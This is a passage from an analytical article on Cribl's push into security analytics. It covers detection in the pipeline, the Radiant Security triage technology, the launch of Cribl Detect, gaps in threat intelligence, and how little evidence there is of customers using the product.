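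Running rules in the pipeline helps customers who move logs out of their SIEM, because the SIEM's rules no longer cover those logs. Stream could check each firewall record for malicious addresses on its way to storage and send only the matches to the SIEM. That would replace the simplest firewall rules, but any rule that combines several events would have to run elsewhere.

The gain in speed may matter less than it sounds. A rule that runs every five minutes finds an event after two and a half minutes on average, plus the time the data takes to reach storage. Cutting this to a few seconds helps if software then locks the account automatically. If the alert waits half an hour for an analyst, the customer will hardly notice the difference.

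Cribl is right to recommend the method for high-confidence conditions. The encoded PowerShell rule could run in the pipeline because it needs only one event, but that would only make its hundreds of false alarms a month arrive sooner.

Cribl's staff have shown different degrees of enthusiasm for these detections. In its agenda for CriblCon, its September customer conference, Cribl advertised a session on moving detections "directly into the telemetry stream", including correlating events before any system indexes them. On 3 September, Sharp wrote for Cribl that CrowdStrike had been promoting detection in the pipeline since it bought Onum. He saw real value in processing security data early, but thought the broader claim "collapses several different jobs into one". The two positions are compatible if Cribl correlates events over short periods in the pipeline and leaves longer patterns to stored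 data. Sharp's position is more convincing because it accounts for the rules that need weeks of history.

### Investigating alerts

Cribl addressed triage next, announcing on 19 August that it had bought technology from Radiant Security that could "autonomously triage, investigate, and resolve security alerts". It described the purchase as "technology assets", including intellectual property, rather than the whole company, so Radiant's engineers and customers may not have been part of the deal. Without those engineers, Cribl's own developers would have to learn how the software works before they could change it.

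Many older tools for handling alerts follow a playbook, a fixed list of steps written in advance. Cribl says Radiant's software instead works out a new set of checks for each alert and runs them on the customer's telemetry wherever it is stored. The software could therefore investigate alerts that no playbook covers. But two similar alerts might get different investigations, which would make it harder for a manager to check that the software is working properly.

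"Resolve" is also ambiguous. It could mean closing a false alarm, which needs access only to the alert, or locking an account, which needs permission to change other systems. Only the second would fill the gap in response that Sosnowski described. A customer should find out which it means before connecting the software, because an AI that wrongly locks accounts can quickly do a lot of damage.

In August Cribl was still "adapting" Radiant's technology to run on its platform. It has probably made progress since then, because its current company description includes an "AI SOC" among the products its platform powers. But in November Cribl didn't list an AI SOC as a separate product in its AWS marketplace entry. It may have put the technology into another product.

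### Cribl Detect

In July, Cribl was describing a route towards an alternative to the SIEM. Eleven weeks later, on 29 September, it introduced Cribl Detect, according to Cribl's *Press Releases*, and it now advertises the product with the line "It's a SIEM, but not as you know it".

Eleven weeks is very little time to build a SIEM, so Cribl almost certainly didn't start from nothing. When it published its conference agenda over the summer, it already had a head of engineering for security products, Bani Shahbaz, who was due to present "something we've been building". Much of the rest probably came from its Stream, Lake and Search products.

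In the AWS marketplace, Cribl describes Detect as finding threats in the stream, closing gaps in detection coverage, speeding up investigations and threat hunts, and keeping complete logs in low-cost storage. The stream detections match the August announcement, and Cribl Lake already provided the storage. Closing coverage gaps is CardinalOps's speciality. Mumcuoglu, who ran CardinalOps, also wrote one of the two launch posts listed in Cribl's *Announcements*, "A new way to SIEM starts with a new foundation". Detect therefore very likely uses CardinalOps technology, but this doesn't establish how much of the older product it includes, or whether it can repair rules in a customer's Splunk system as CardinalOps could.

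Cribl doesn't mention threat intelligence, case management or response in that marketplace description. The description is only one sentence long, so the omission is weak evidence that Detect lacks them.

Cribl's last purchase of the year, Tero, added little to this list. Cribl announced the purchase on 10 November and presented it as a way to strengthen its observability business, not its SIEM.

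The table matches the functions the analysts listed to the closest thing Cribl had by late November.

| Function | Closest Cribl equivalent | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Checks for known malicious indicators in Stream | Stream detection is part of Detect; the source of the indicators is unclear |
| Threat hunting | Search and its Investigations feature | At least one customer has used both |
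| Native analytics | Queries in Search, with AI help | On sale, but customers may have to build much of the analysis |
| Case management | Notebooks in Search | In use as a record of an investigation; no clear sign of a full case system |
| Detection content | CardinalOps's rules | Announced in August and probably part of Detect |
| Alert triage | Radiant Security's technology | Cribl was adapting it in August; current status unclear |
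| Response | Radiant Security's technology, if it can act on other systems | Unclear |

### The gap in threat intelligence

Abraham pointed out that many SIEM vendors employ their own threat intelligence teams and also let customers add information from outside providers. When Cribl's stream detections check for malicious addresses, their accuracy depends on the list they check against. A customer that already pays for such a list could perhaps load it into Stream, but one that relied on its SIEM vendor for the list would need a replacement.

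Cribl has had this problem itself. In a 1 September post, "How Cribl's security team solved their threat intelligence problem", members of the team described how they had kept indicators, such as malicious addresses and file names, in emails, PDFs, browser bookmarks and chat threads (Cribl, 2026). They copied the indicators into a SIEM search by hand, updated their lists of blocked addresses and then started again, with no clear rule for how long to keep each indicator or who should review it. Solving the problem for one team is useful experience, but it is much less than employing researchers who follow criminal groups and supply customers with new indicators every day.

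### What customers can buy and what they run

Customers can apparently buy Detect. By 21 November Cribl was including it in the cloud suite it sells through AWS, where a single pool of prepaid credits covers every product. An existing customer could therefore try Detect without negotiating a separate licence, but would have fewer credits left for Stream or Search. Cribl hadn't published a rate for Detect, so the customer would need a quote to know how quickly Detect would use up its credits. AWS also advertises a free trial of the suite but doesn't say whether the trial includes Detect.

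There is much less evidence that customers are using Cribl Detect. None seems to have said publicly that it has replaced its SIEM with the product, or even that it runs the two side by side. This is unsurprising, because the product was two months old and a large company can easily take longer than that to choose a SIEM, before it moves any rules.

The customers due to speak at CriblCon were mostly using Cribl's older products. NOS, a Portuguese telecommunications company, had built a pipeline for more than 40,000 event sources after its old SIEM became "a single point of failure". Velera, facing double-digit annual increases in logging costs, had cut the logs it took in by 60 per cent and reported more than $1 million in measurable return. Copart's security team wanted a central data layer that would work with several SIEMs and data lakes. All three examples support Cribl's argument about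 controlling data. But Cribl published these summaries before it launched Detect, and none of the companies described running detection rules in a Cribl SIEM.

The closest example of Cribl doing a SIEM's work is at South Australia Power Networks, which holds an annual exercise where its analysts respond to attacks based on real incidents. In an earlier exercise, the analysts lost time switching between tools and rewriting queries for each one, and their notes fell behind the investigation. They later used the "Run Investigation" feature in Cribl Search to start searches in ordinary language, and kept their notes and queries together in a Cribl Notebook. That let them reconstruct the attack's timeline automatically.

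By the company's account, this shortened the average time to resolve an incident, though the conference summary gives no figure. The exercise is still good evidence that analysts can investigate a serious incident in Cribl, which partly answers Abraham's concern about threat-hunting workflows. But Cribl labelled Investigations a "Preview" in its 22 July release, meaning that customers could try the feature before it was finished. And because everyone in an exercise expects an attack, it doesn't test whether hundreds of rules would have raised the right alerts on an ordinary day.

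There seems to be no independent assessment of Cribl Detect so far. The Datatech Times' *Cribl enters SIEM market and launches AI gateway StreamAI* (2026) covered the launch, but the publication disclosed that its AI assistant had drafted the article from Cribl's announcement before an editor checked it. The 4.3 rating on AWS is for Cribl's whole cloud suite, so it reveals little about Detect. Abraham and Sosnowski gave their views in July, and Chris DePuy of 650 Group and Andrew Braunberg of Omdia, another research firm, praised Cribl's approach in its August press releases, all before there was a finished product to judge.
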